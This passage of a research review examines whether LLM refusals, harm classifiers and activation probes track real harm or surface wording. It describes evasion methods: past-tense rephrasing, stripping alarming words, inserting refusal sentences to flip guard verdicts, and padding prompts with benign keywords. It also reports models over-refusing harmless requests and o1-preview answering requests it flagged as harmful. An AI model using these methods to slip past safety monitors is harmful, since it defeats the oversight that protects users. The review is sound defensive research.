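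They also found that the attack worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content than on fraud or hacking. They attribute this to more conspicuous words in the first group of requests, which may be enough to trigger a refusal. That fits a vocabulary cue, though they did not test it by changing the words.

Fine-tuning could close much of the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a stock refusal. They then tested it on the other 50 requests and measured how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

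| Share of refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense success (GPT-4 judge) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The improvement carried over to requests outside the training data, as one would expect if the original training had lacked examples of this form. But over-refusal also rose, so the model became more cautious in general, and at the larger shares much of the improvement may come from that added caution.

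In December 2024 a group at Google DeepMind asked a broader question. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful question also handles related questions that people might plausibly type. They counted a natural prompt x′ as related to a refused question x if

1 − cos(E(x), E(x′)) < ε,

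where E(x) is the embedding of x, cos is cosine similarity, and ε is a small distance. They did not tell the model that wrote the related questions to evade refusals, and they did not optimise the questions against the model under test. GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers for 82% of the original questions, and GPT-3.5 for 93%.

Addepalli and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms may rely too much on surface features, but their result is weaker evidence for this than the wording ladder is. Two texts with similar embeddings can be requests for different things, and the generated questions contained details the originals lacked. The method could also produce up to 1,000 questions for each original before filtering, which gives a model many more chances to fail than Karne's eight. Still, the questions did not have to look like attacks, so the failures are not limited to carefully engineered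 prompts.

More recently, Golchin and Wetter had a model rewrite requests from three benchmarks to remove their alarming language. The average share of requests that drew harmful answers from ten models rose from about one in ten or less to roughly four in five or more. Their rewriting also changed the setting of the requests, and they did not test the two changes separately, so the increase does not show how much the alarming words mattered on their own. Golchin and Wetter nonetheless attribute the original refusals largely to those words.

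GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. If it mistook a changed request for one that kept the original intent, it could make the same mistake when grading the answer. Golchin and Wetter compared its verdicts on 100 responses with the majority view of three human experts and found 90% agreement on safety and 94% on whether the answer was practical. This supports its grading, but nobody independently checked whether the rewritten requests still asked for the same thing.

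### Familiar test prompts, judges and settings

Benchmark requests have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training alongside refusals. It might then refuse only the wording it recognises and answer new versions. Karne's data make this unlikely to be the main cause. Claude wrote 312 of the 647 blunt versions, so their text was new, yet Gemma answered at most 12 of those 312. The same numbers suggest that machine authorship alone does not lead to an answer, since Gemma was also very likely to refuse Claude's blunt requests.

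Familiarity with a prompt can also make a model look less safe. One small informal test gave several models a published scenario in which an AI trader is pressured to use inside information, along with 200 rewordings of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved properly on every version. Llama 3.3 used the information in more than 85% of runs on the published text and in about 1% on much shorter versions. Qwen 3 almost never used it on much shorter versions but did so about 30% of the time on slightly shorter ones. The scenario tests what an agent does under pressure, not whether an assistant refuses a request. A single scenario cannot establish a general pattern, but these results are a reason not to assume that a published prompt always makes a model look safer than it is.

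Errors by the judge could also distort the results. In the past-tense study, the three judges' attack success rates differ by 30 points or more on some models. For GPT-4o mini, the rule-based judge counted 34% of replies to direct requests as successful attacks, while the other two counted 1%. But all three found a large increase in attack success on every model, so their disagreement casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on whether it exists.

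Karne's main compliance judge, Claude Opus 5, seems to undercount answers, so the true numbers of answered requests are probably higher than those in the table. Two people who labelled 300 responses agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) but less well with the judge (0.60 and 0.63). In most of the disagreements, the judge labelled a response evasive and the people labelled it helpful. Karne also used the same Claude model to write the versions, check them and judge the responses but, unlike Golchin and Wetter, had people check samples of both the rewording and the grading.

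The test settings may matter more for present-day assistants. Karne ran Gemma without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the assistant) and with reasoning switched off. Golchin and Wetter also turned reasoning off or down wherever they could. A model that reasons before replying might notice an implied aim more often.

The evidence is old and mixed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and found that harmful requests phrased in the past tense succeeded 78% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge and 50% with Llama-3 70B. Many of the answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker than those of the other models. In some cases, the summary of its reasoning showed that o1-preview recognised the request might be harmful but answered anyway because the question was about the past.

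### Harmless requests that contain alarming words

If an assistant relies on alarming words, we would expect it to also refuse harmless requests that contain them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test for this kind of over-refusal. It keeps the suspicious words and changes the intent, which is the reverse of the wording ladder.

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions in ten groups of 25. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and others apply a violent word to a harmless target, as in killing a Python process (stopping a running program). Other groups cover video games, definitions, historical events and fictional characters. Another 200 questions are clearly unsafe versions made with small edits, so that a model cannot score well by answering everything.

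In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, and a Mistral model without extra safety instructions refused 0.8%, though it also answered the most dangerous questions. Röttger and colleagues attribute the failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to particular words.

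Some results from the same study complicate that explanation. Without its system prompt, the same Llama 2 model fully refused only 14%, so the prompt caused much of the problem. Adding a safety prompt to the Mistral model raised its full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4's refusals were concentrated on questions about fictional characters, such as a request for James Bond's social security number, and it refused 52% of these. That looks more like a privacy rule applied too broadly than a reaction to violent words.

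These figures are for models from 2023 and are weak evidence about current assistants. The most recent XSTest scores come from Karne's 2026 experiments, which tested guards rather than assistants. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat messages, the four unmodified guards flagged 0% to 4% of the harmless questions. These low rates do not show that a current assistant would answer the questions.

XSTest prompts are short and clearly harmless, which makes them easy to grade but somewhat artificial. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts at scale with an automated pipeline, so it tests over-refusal with synthetic text. It counts refusing any request that has a safe and plausible answer as over-refusal, including borderline cases such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could ask the same question while claiming to be a shop owner,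 so refusing it is less clearly a mistake than refusing to explain where to buy a soft drink.

Lenient assistants often answer more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones, while cautious assistants do the opposite. A shortcut based on explicit wording should cause both errors in the same assistant. In a rough comparison from the past-tense study, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 74% of harmful past-tense requests but refused only 3% of harmless requests, which looks like leniency. Llama-3 8B, run with a system prompt that encouraged refusals, answered 27% of the harmful requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones.

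The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 2% refusal examples did slightly better than Llama-3 8B on harmful requests (24%) and much better on harmless ones (6%), so the choice between caution and leniency does not fully explain the difference. Llama-3 8B was worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, possibly because it reacted to the topic and not the wording, since the harmless requests in this test shared their topics with the harmful ones. Running harmful and harmless wording ladders on the same assistant would help separate these explanations. Karne wrote harmless ladders but used them to train and test guards.

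## Whether harm classifiers follow wording or harm

A harm classifier is easier to test for shortcuts than an assistant because it returns a label or a score, so nobody has to grade a written reply. A researcher can reword a prompt without changing the harm and see whether the output changes.

### Words that lean towards one label

WildGuard, the open guard by Han, Rao and colleagues, learned from a dataset called WildGuardMix. Its harmful prompts are mostly commands and its harmless prompts are mostly questions. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, asked whether the guard had learned this pattern. To find the words tied to each label, they computed a score called local mutual information:

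LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) is how often the word w and the label y occur together, and the fraction is the label's rate among prompts containing the word divided by its rate overall. The z-score of Gardner and colleagues measures how surprising an association is, whereas LMI multiplies the association's strength by its frequency and so favours common words. Suppose half of the prompts in a dataset are harmful. A word that appears in 1% of prompts, 95% of which are harmful, has an LMI of about 0.006. A word that appears in 40% of prompts, 65% of which are harmful, has an LMI of about 0.068, eleven times as much.

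This explains why the resulting lists contain few words that sound dangerous. The five entries most strongly tied to the harmless label are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Entries tied to the harmful label include "write", "generate" and "create", along with function words such as "the" and "of".

Tasawong and colleagues then ran two tests on WildGuard and on NemoGuard, an NVIDIA guard trained on the Aegis 2.0 dataset. In the first, they strung together between 1 and 100 words from the guard's harmful list to make meaningless prompts such as "controversial target from against". Both guards generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which did not happen with strings of random words. The guards were therefore not just flagging gibberish. But some listed words carry meaning, so a string of words like "controversial" and "target" may resemble a garbled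 harmful request, and flagging it is not clearly an error.

The other test avoids this problem by leaving the request itself intact. The researchers took 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench and added up to 100 words from the harmless list to the end of each. WildGuard then missed 20 of them and NemoGuard missed 135. The recall figures in the same study imply that WildGuard missed about 5 and NemoGuard about 40 before the additions, so the extra words account for roughly 15 of WildGuard's misses and 95 of NemoGuard's.

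WildGuard was no more vulnerable than NemoGuard, even though its training data associates words with labels more strongly. Words from WildGuard's harmless list make up 33.0% of the words in its harmless training prompts and 9.6% in its harmful ones. For NemoGuard the shares are 28.8% and 24.8%, so its listed words are much weaker evidence of the label. One possible reason WildGuard was not more vulnerable is that it gives very extreme scores, as Tasawong and colleagues note. The test counts only changed verdicts, so it would miss a large shift in score that does not cross the cutoff.

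#### What happened when the words shifted

The researchers also compared WildGuard's results on six benchmarks with the share of words from its harmful list in each. Precision in the table is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Dataset | Harmful-list words in harmless prompts | Harmful-list words in harmful prompts | WildGuard recall | WildGuard precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training data | 16.5% | 34.4% | – | – |
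| WildGuardTest | 27.6% | 34.7% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 29.8% | 28.3% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26.3% | 24.7% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 23.8% | 30.5% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
| XSTest | 13.2% | 13.5% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 34.3% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

In five of the six benchmarks, the harmless prompts contain far more words from the harmful list than the harmless training prompts did, and the guard's precision is below 70% in four of those five. In the sixth, XSTest, the harmless prompts are mostly questions like those in the training data, and precision is almost perfect. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the guard relies on keywords and performs worse when their distribution shifts.

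Precision is a poor measure for comparing benchmarks, however, because it depends on the share of harmful prompts in each one. A guard that catches every harmful prompt and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 91% when half the prompts are harmful and 53% when a tenth are. The benchmarks also differ in subject and in what their makers counted as harm.

The XSTest row is evidence against a purely word-based rule. XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts have almost the same share of harmful-list words, and the harmful ones contain more words from the harmless list (36.2% versus 29.4%). A rule that counted these words would do no better than chance. WildGuard's scores imply that it caught 183 of the 200 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 250 harmless ones, so it must use something beyond the lists.

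The JailbreakBench results fit the keyword explanation better. The benchmark's harmful and harmless halves are both full of harmful-list words, and the guard caught 99 of 100 harmful prompts but also flagged about 45 of 100 harmless ones. The two halves share their topics as well as their style, so a guard that reacted to topic would make the same mistakes. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that the guard responds partly to what a request asks for but also leans towards treating commands as harmful.

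#### What it cost to remove the reliance

Tasawong and colleagues tried to subtract the effect of the keywords without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and ran the guard on the result. Whatever score the shuffled version received, they reasoned, came from the words alone. The corrected score was

f_corrected(X) = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

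where f is the guard's raw score, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on how many listed words the prompt contains. They corrected for one list at a time.

Averaged over the six benchmarks, fully correcting for the harmful list raised precision from 69.2% to 75.0% and lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Fully correcting for the harmless list raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%. Partially correcting for the harmful list gave the best overall balance, but it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 79.6 to 80.8.

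Some of this loss may come from the method. A shuffled request for help with a poisoning still contains "poison", so the subtraction also removes legitimate evidence of harm. The study does not compare the correction with simply changing the cutoff, which also trades recall for precision. It does show that the keywords helped the guard on many prompts. The researchers conclude that developers have to deal with the problem during training.

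They attribute the keyword patterns to synthetic data, but they did not compare guards trained on model-written prompts with guards trained on human-written ones. WildGuardMix takes many of its harmless prompts from older human-written datasets, so the contrast between questions and commands may partly reflect the choice of sources.

### Refusal phrases in harmful responses

Many guards also check what the assistant wrote, and here the training data can contain a far stronger cue. Section one mentioned that no refusal of a harmful request in WildGuardMix carries the label "harmful". Feng, Zang and colleagues at the University of Sydney and Alibaba, who made that audit in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted 21,286 responses to harmful prompts:

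| | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
| Compliance | 2,294 | 8,341 |

The cell is empty because of how developers collect responses. They need harmful and harmless answers to the same kind of prompt, so they send the prompt to a model with safety training, which declines, and to one without it, which answers. In WildGuardMix, Han and colleagues got the same split by attaching an instruction to refuse or comply to each prompt. The labels are correct, but neither method produces a response that declines in its first sentence and gives the harmful information in its second.

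Under Gardner and colleagues' test, refusal has a z-score of about 83 for the unharmful label, far above the threshold of about 5 for SNLI. GR-Train, the dataset used to train the GuardReasoner family of guards, has the same gap, except that 114 of its 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled harmful.

#### Inserting a refusal

To test whether guards had learned this cue, Feng and colleagues inserted a short refusal sentence before each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. They left the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged, so the harmful content remained. They used three refusal sentences based on common ones in WildGuardMix, and three control sentences: a promise of the requested information, a remark that the topic involves safety, and an unrelated fact about geography. A response counted as flipped if the guard flagged the original but stopped flagging it after at least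 one of the three insertions.

| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
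| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis 2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

These percentages are shares of all 282 harmful responses, including those a guard had already missed and so could not flip on. WildGuard flagged only 67.38% of the originals, so the refusals reversed about 56% of its correct detections. The most effective sentence alone also reached 37.72%, so the figure does not depend on allowing three tries.

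The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. Feng and colleagues cut their sentences into pieces and inserted each piece into responses for WildGuard to judge. A fragment that mentioned the request without declining it flipped none of WildGuard's verdicts. A bare statement of inability flipped the verdict on 4.63% of responses, and the full sentence flipped 21.35%. An apology alone flipped 7.12%, and the same apology followed by the full refusal flipped 37.72%. A single word can't easily explain this pattern. WildGuard seems to have learned to recognise the act of refusing and to count it as evidence of safety even when a harmful answer follows.

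WildGuard has a separate label for refusals, which changed in only 61.6% of the cases where an inserted sentence flipped its harm verdict. The share was 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B. So a guard can correctly label that the assistant complied and still rate the response as less harmful because it opens with an apology.

#### Guards trained on more varied responses

The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data changed their verdicts about as often in response to a geography fact or another control as in response to a refusal. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 harmless responses written by Gemma-2-27B. Some decline outright, while others offer an alternative, explain the danger or redirect the conversation, so a refusal is one of several signs of a safe response in this data.

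These additions are synthetic too, which is evidence against machine authorship as the cause of the refusal cue. The datasets differ instead in the range of responses their makers asked for. But the comparison is between finished guards, only two of them in the Aegis group, and those two differ from WildGuard in more than their data. Feng and colleagues also do not report how many harmful refusals Aegis 2.0 contains. If it contains none, a refusal there predicts safety as reliably as in WildGuardMix, and the improvement must come from other cues that the guards could learn.

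Robustness to this cue does not seem to carry over to others. NemoGuard was also trained on Aegis 2.0 data, and when Tasawong and colleagues added words from the harmless list to harmful prompts, it passed far more of them than WildGuard did.

Among the guards with undisclosed data, the large versions barely exceed their control rates, and only Llama Guard 3 1B clearly exceeds its own. The smaller version in each family was generally weaker, by an average of six to seven percentage points across two benchmarks and three insertion points. Some of the highest rates came from sentences added at the end of a response, where WildGuard reached 59.39% on the Aegis 2.0 test set. Feng and colleagues report controls only for the start of a response, so it is unclear how much of the effect at the end is specific to refusals.

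The insertions are artificial, and the study does not measure how often an assistant declines and then helps anyway. A user could still easily attempt the attack by asking the assistant to begin every answer with an apology.

### Guards on the wording ladder

Both studies so far add text to a request or a response. Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* instead tested four guards on complete, natural sentences. It ran them on every version in its wording ladder, which has 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness. Each guard used the same cutoff at all three levels, set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations.

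| Guard | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B (OpenAI) | 59% | 74% | 76% |

All four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. For the first three, most of the rise came with the step from indirect to direct wording, and less came with the charged vocabulary of the blunt versions. Naming the act in neutral language was therefore usually enough for these three to flag a request.

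The main result therefore does not depend on the contrast between direct and blunt versions, which the human checkers confirmed less consistently.

#### Recall on the requests that the assistant answers

A guard adds protection only when the assistant would have given a harmful answer. Karne therefore split the requests by whether Gemma-4-31B, the assistant in the main experiment, answered or refused them. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions.

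| Guard, indirect versions only | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |

Llama Guard 3's recall was 6.4 times as high on requests that Gemma refused as on those it answered. The two recall columns would match if the guards' misses were unrelated to Gemma's. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, Llama Guard 3 missed 321, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153.

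Gemma might answer the milder requests, which guards also flag less often. Karne checked this by splitting the results into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88, though severity can still vary within a category. The overlap also appeared with a second assistant, Qwen3-32B, but for gpt-oss-safeguard the gap was so small that the ratio rounds to 1.0.

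### Why a guard can rank requests well and still miss them

The last column of the table gives AUROC, the usual summary of a classifier's quality. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Despite a high AUROC of 0.96 on indirect requests, WildGuard flagged only 54% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

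Both figures are correct because they measure different things. AUROC is the share of harmless messages that score below a harmful request, averaged over all harmful requests. A harmful request that outscores 95% of the harmless messages therefore contributes 0.95 to the average, close to the maximum of 1. A guard set to flag 1% of harmless messages misses the same request, because its cutoff is above the scores of 99% of the harmless messages.

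The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the missed requests scored. WildGuard flagged 54% of the indirect requests, and each of these outscored at least 99% of the harmless messages. The overall average is 0.96, so the other 46% must have outscored about 92% of harmless messages on average. The same calculation gives about 75% for the requests that Qwen3Guard missed and about 65% for those that Llama Guard 3 missed. Softer wording therefore moved many of WildGuard's scores from the top 1% to the top 10%, while Llama Guard 3 barely separated many indirect requests from ordinary chat.

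WildGuard's result also bears on whether indirect requests contain enough evidence for a guard to act on. WildGuard scored these requests higher than most ordinary messages, so it was responding to something in the text. That could be the hidden aim or just the subject, since ordinary chat messages rarely mention crime. Comparing the indirect requests with harmless ones on the same subjects would help separate the two.

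A developer could lower the cutoff, which helps some guards much more than others. At a 10% false-positive rate, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. On average, the four guards missed more than a third of the requests at that rate, and they still flagged refused requests more often than answered ones. A 10% false-positive rate is also too high for most services. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, it produces 990 false alarms.

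The cutoff also depends on which harmless messages the developer uses to set it. When Karne replaced the WildChat messages with messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log, the old cutoffs flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of them. Returning to 1% required cutoffs that flagged fewer messages, and Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330 of the 344. A guard's recall therefore means little unless the reader knows which harmless messages the developer used to set the cutoff.

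### The guard that reasons over a written policy

gpt-oss-safeguard varied least with wording, by 17 percentage points compared with 45 to 79 for the others. It reads a policy supplied by the developer and reasons about the request before giving a verdict. It is tempting to conclude that a guard which works from a description of harm avoids the shortcuts of one that learned from labelled examples.

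Karne's setup gives some support for this, but the policy cannot be the whole explanation. The policy in the main test mirrored the list of harms that Llama Guard 3 uses, yet gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 59% of indirect requests and Llama Guard 3 flagged 15%. Qwen3Guard, which also takes a written policy as input according to its developers, flagged 40%. gpt-oss-safeguard differs from the others in how it applies the policy, and perhaps also because of its size, since it has 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the others have seven or eight billion. Karne did not test the same model without its reasoning, or a smaller version of it.

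Reasoning alone does not appear to protect a guard model from every cue. GuardReasoner also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but the refusal sentences still flipped the 8B version's verdict on 15.96% of harmful responses. But the GuardReasoner models were trained on GR-Train, where refusal predicts the label almost perfectly, so their reasoning may just repeat that cue.

Part of the flat result may also come from the test's cutoff. gpt-oss-safeguard gives scores so close to 1 that the 1% cutoff was within a hundred-millionth of 1, where rounding noise decides some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next, so Karne reported the majority of three runs. If some plainly harmful requests fall just below the cutoff by chance, the flag rate on blunt requests drops and the guard looks less sensitive to wording than it is. This could help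 explain why it flagged only 76% of the blunt versions when the other guards flagged at least 94%.

The guard was also still weaker on requests that Gemma answered. On the direct versions, which state their aim openly, it caught 78% of the requests that Gemma refused and 39% of those that Gemma answered, the second-widest gap at that level, after Llama Guard 3's. Its relatively even results on indirect requests are a reason to study this kind of guard further, but they are not evidence that it judges intent alone.

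### Guards on prompts they have not seen

A guard can also do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the benchmark. Learning a style and memorising prompts both produce high scores on familiar tests and lower scores elsewhere. A developer can fix contamination by writing new test prompts, but a guard with a style shortcut may pass those too if they share the old style.

Holding out whole datasets can reduce both problems. The developer trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) builds such a test for classifiers of malicious prompts from 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. It merges two datasets that use the same password-guarding task, because training on one would leak information about the other. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless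 ones.

Because so many of the datasets contain only one label, a random split would be misleading. Each dataset has its own format and vocabulary, so a classifier could score well on held-out examples by recognising the dataset and inferring the label from it. Holding out a whole dataset removes this shortcut. But a new dataset usually brings new subjects and kinds of attack as well as a new style, so a lower score would show that the classifier generalises poorly without showing which change was responsible.

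A simpler approach is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy overall but fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. Young suggests that the guards had trained on the public benchmarks.

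The different mix of prompts in the two sets cannot explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Only ten of the new prompts are harmless, while the public set includes hundreds of harmless ones, so a lenient guard would do worse on the new set even if it had memorised nothing. But Qwen3Guard classified only 49 of the new prompts correctly, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%. On the public prompts, it caught at least about 84% of the 800 harmful ones, even if all its mistakes were on harmful prompts. This lower bound allows for the fact that Young's listed sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total.

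The comparison cannot separate the effects of memorisation and style. More than half of the new prompts present the harmful request as academic research or corporate work, while 700 of the public harmful prompts come from collections of known jailbreaks. A guard that had never seen any of the public prompts could still do worse on the new ones because of their professional tone. Granite Guardian's small drop is not clearly a success, because its overall accuracy was below 80% and it was one of two guards that sometimes produced harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

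Another apparent case of memorisation may come from testing a detector on a task it was not built for. *GuardNet* (2026) found that protectai-v2, a small detector, had an F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an assistant's instructions. The JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, and contain no injection.

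Karne's ladder offers a cleaner way to tell style from memorised text, because no guard can have trained on the 312 blunt versions that Claude wrote for it. Guards that depended on having seen the exact text should have missed many of these. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard each flagged 99% of all the blunt versions. Even if every miss was a new sentence, each caught about 97% of the new ones, and Llama Guard 3 caught about 86%.

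These guards therefore recognise blunt requests they have not seen before, but miss many indirect ones. The requests came from public benchmarks, so a guard might still have learned which harms those benchmarks cover. But that familiarity would apply equally to all three versions of a request, so it cannot by itself explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt ones and 15% of the indirect ones.

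## What models represent internally about harm and wording

When a model answers an indirect harmful request, it may not represent the harm internally, or the mild wording may make that representation too weak to produce a refusal. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers try to distinguish them by examining the numbers the model computes while processing the request.

### Activations, directions and probes

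A language model converts each token of a request into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises these lists in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the last token can carry information about the whole request. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and check whether harmful and harmless requests fall in different regions.

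The simplest method is to average the points of some harmful requests, average the points of some harmless ones, and subtract:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The result, v, is a unit vector that points from the harmless average towards the harmful one. A new request x with activations z(x) gets the score s(x) = v · z(x), which is higher the further the activations lie in the harmful direction.

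A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It may use a single direction like v or something more complex, and training it leaves the model unchanged. Probes began as a diagnostic tool, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into safety monitors. They need little extra compute because they reuse computation the model does anyway. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a separate language-model monitor.

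A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model processes the same text and checking whether the output changes.

A probe can also learn a shortcut when the model has none, because the probe's direction v captures every difference between the harmful and harmless requests. If the harmful requests are commands and the harmless ones are questions, v will point partly towards commands.

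### Probes that tell two datasets apart

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models. Each probe learned to separate a harmless dataset from a harmful one, using the last layer's activations for the final token. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets but fell sharply on prompts from other datasets. For all the probes in this table, the harmless dataset was Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

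| Model | Harmful training set | Same two datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

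Each of the new datasets has only one label, so the last two columns show recall. A probe that labeled everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the two harmful benchmarks, and the Llama probe in the last row comes close to those scores.

The training data may explain why. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist of instructions. A probe could separate Alpaca from ForbiddenQuestions by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, and it would then classify nearly all of AdvBench as harmless. That would be the reverse of the pattern in WildGuardMix.

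To investigate what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues then tested a Naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short word sequences. Its accuracy on the same pairs of datasets was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. This shows that the probes could have scored well without any information about harm, though it does not prove that they relied on vocabulary.

In their most direct test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased the innocent prompts to change their form as well. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

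| Model | Original prompts | Harm removed, form kept | Harm removed, form changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The cleaned prompts are harmless, but the Gemma probe still flagged about three-quarters of them as harmful. The probes had clearly learned something about the form of AdvBench prompts.

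The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. The probes in the earlier test labelled most unfamiliar text harmless, so they would probably have labelled the paraphrased prompts harmless whether or not any harm remained. A useful control would be to paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way and check whether the probes still flag them. The replacement instructions may also have produced some odd prompts, since they suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

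#### Dataset and harm were the same variable

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so any difference between the two, in topic, sentence form or even punctuation, predicted the label just as well as harm did. This design cannot support their broad conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop while Alpaca instructions usually do not, so the full stop alone almost perfectly separates the two. A probe that reads the final token would be especially likely to pick up this cue. Punctuation is unlikely to explain everything, since Gemma's accuracy on cleaned HarmBench prompts was almost the same as on AdvBench (24.5%).

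The failure also does not seem to come from the models' safety training. Probes on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse, did about as badly on new data as probes on the assistants. For Gemma-3-4b, accuracy on AdvBench was 33.1% with the base model and 34.2% with the assistant. Probes on the first layer, where activations still mostly represent individual words, were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data but also failed on new data. These results fit a shortcut in the probe's training set better than a shortcut in the model.

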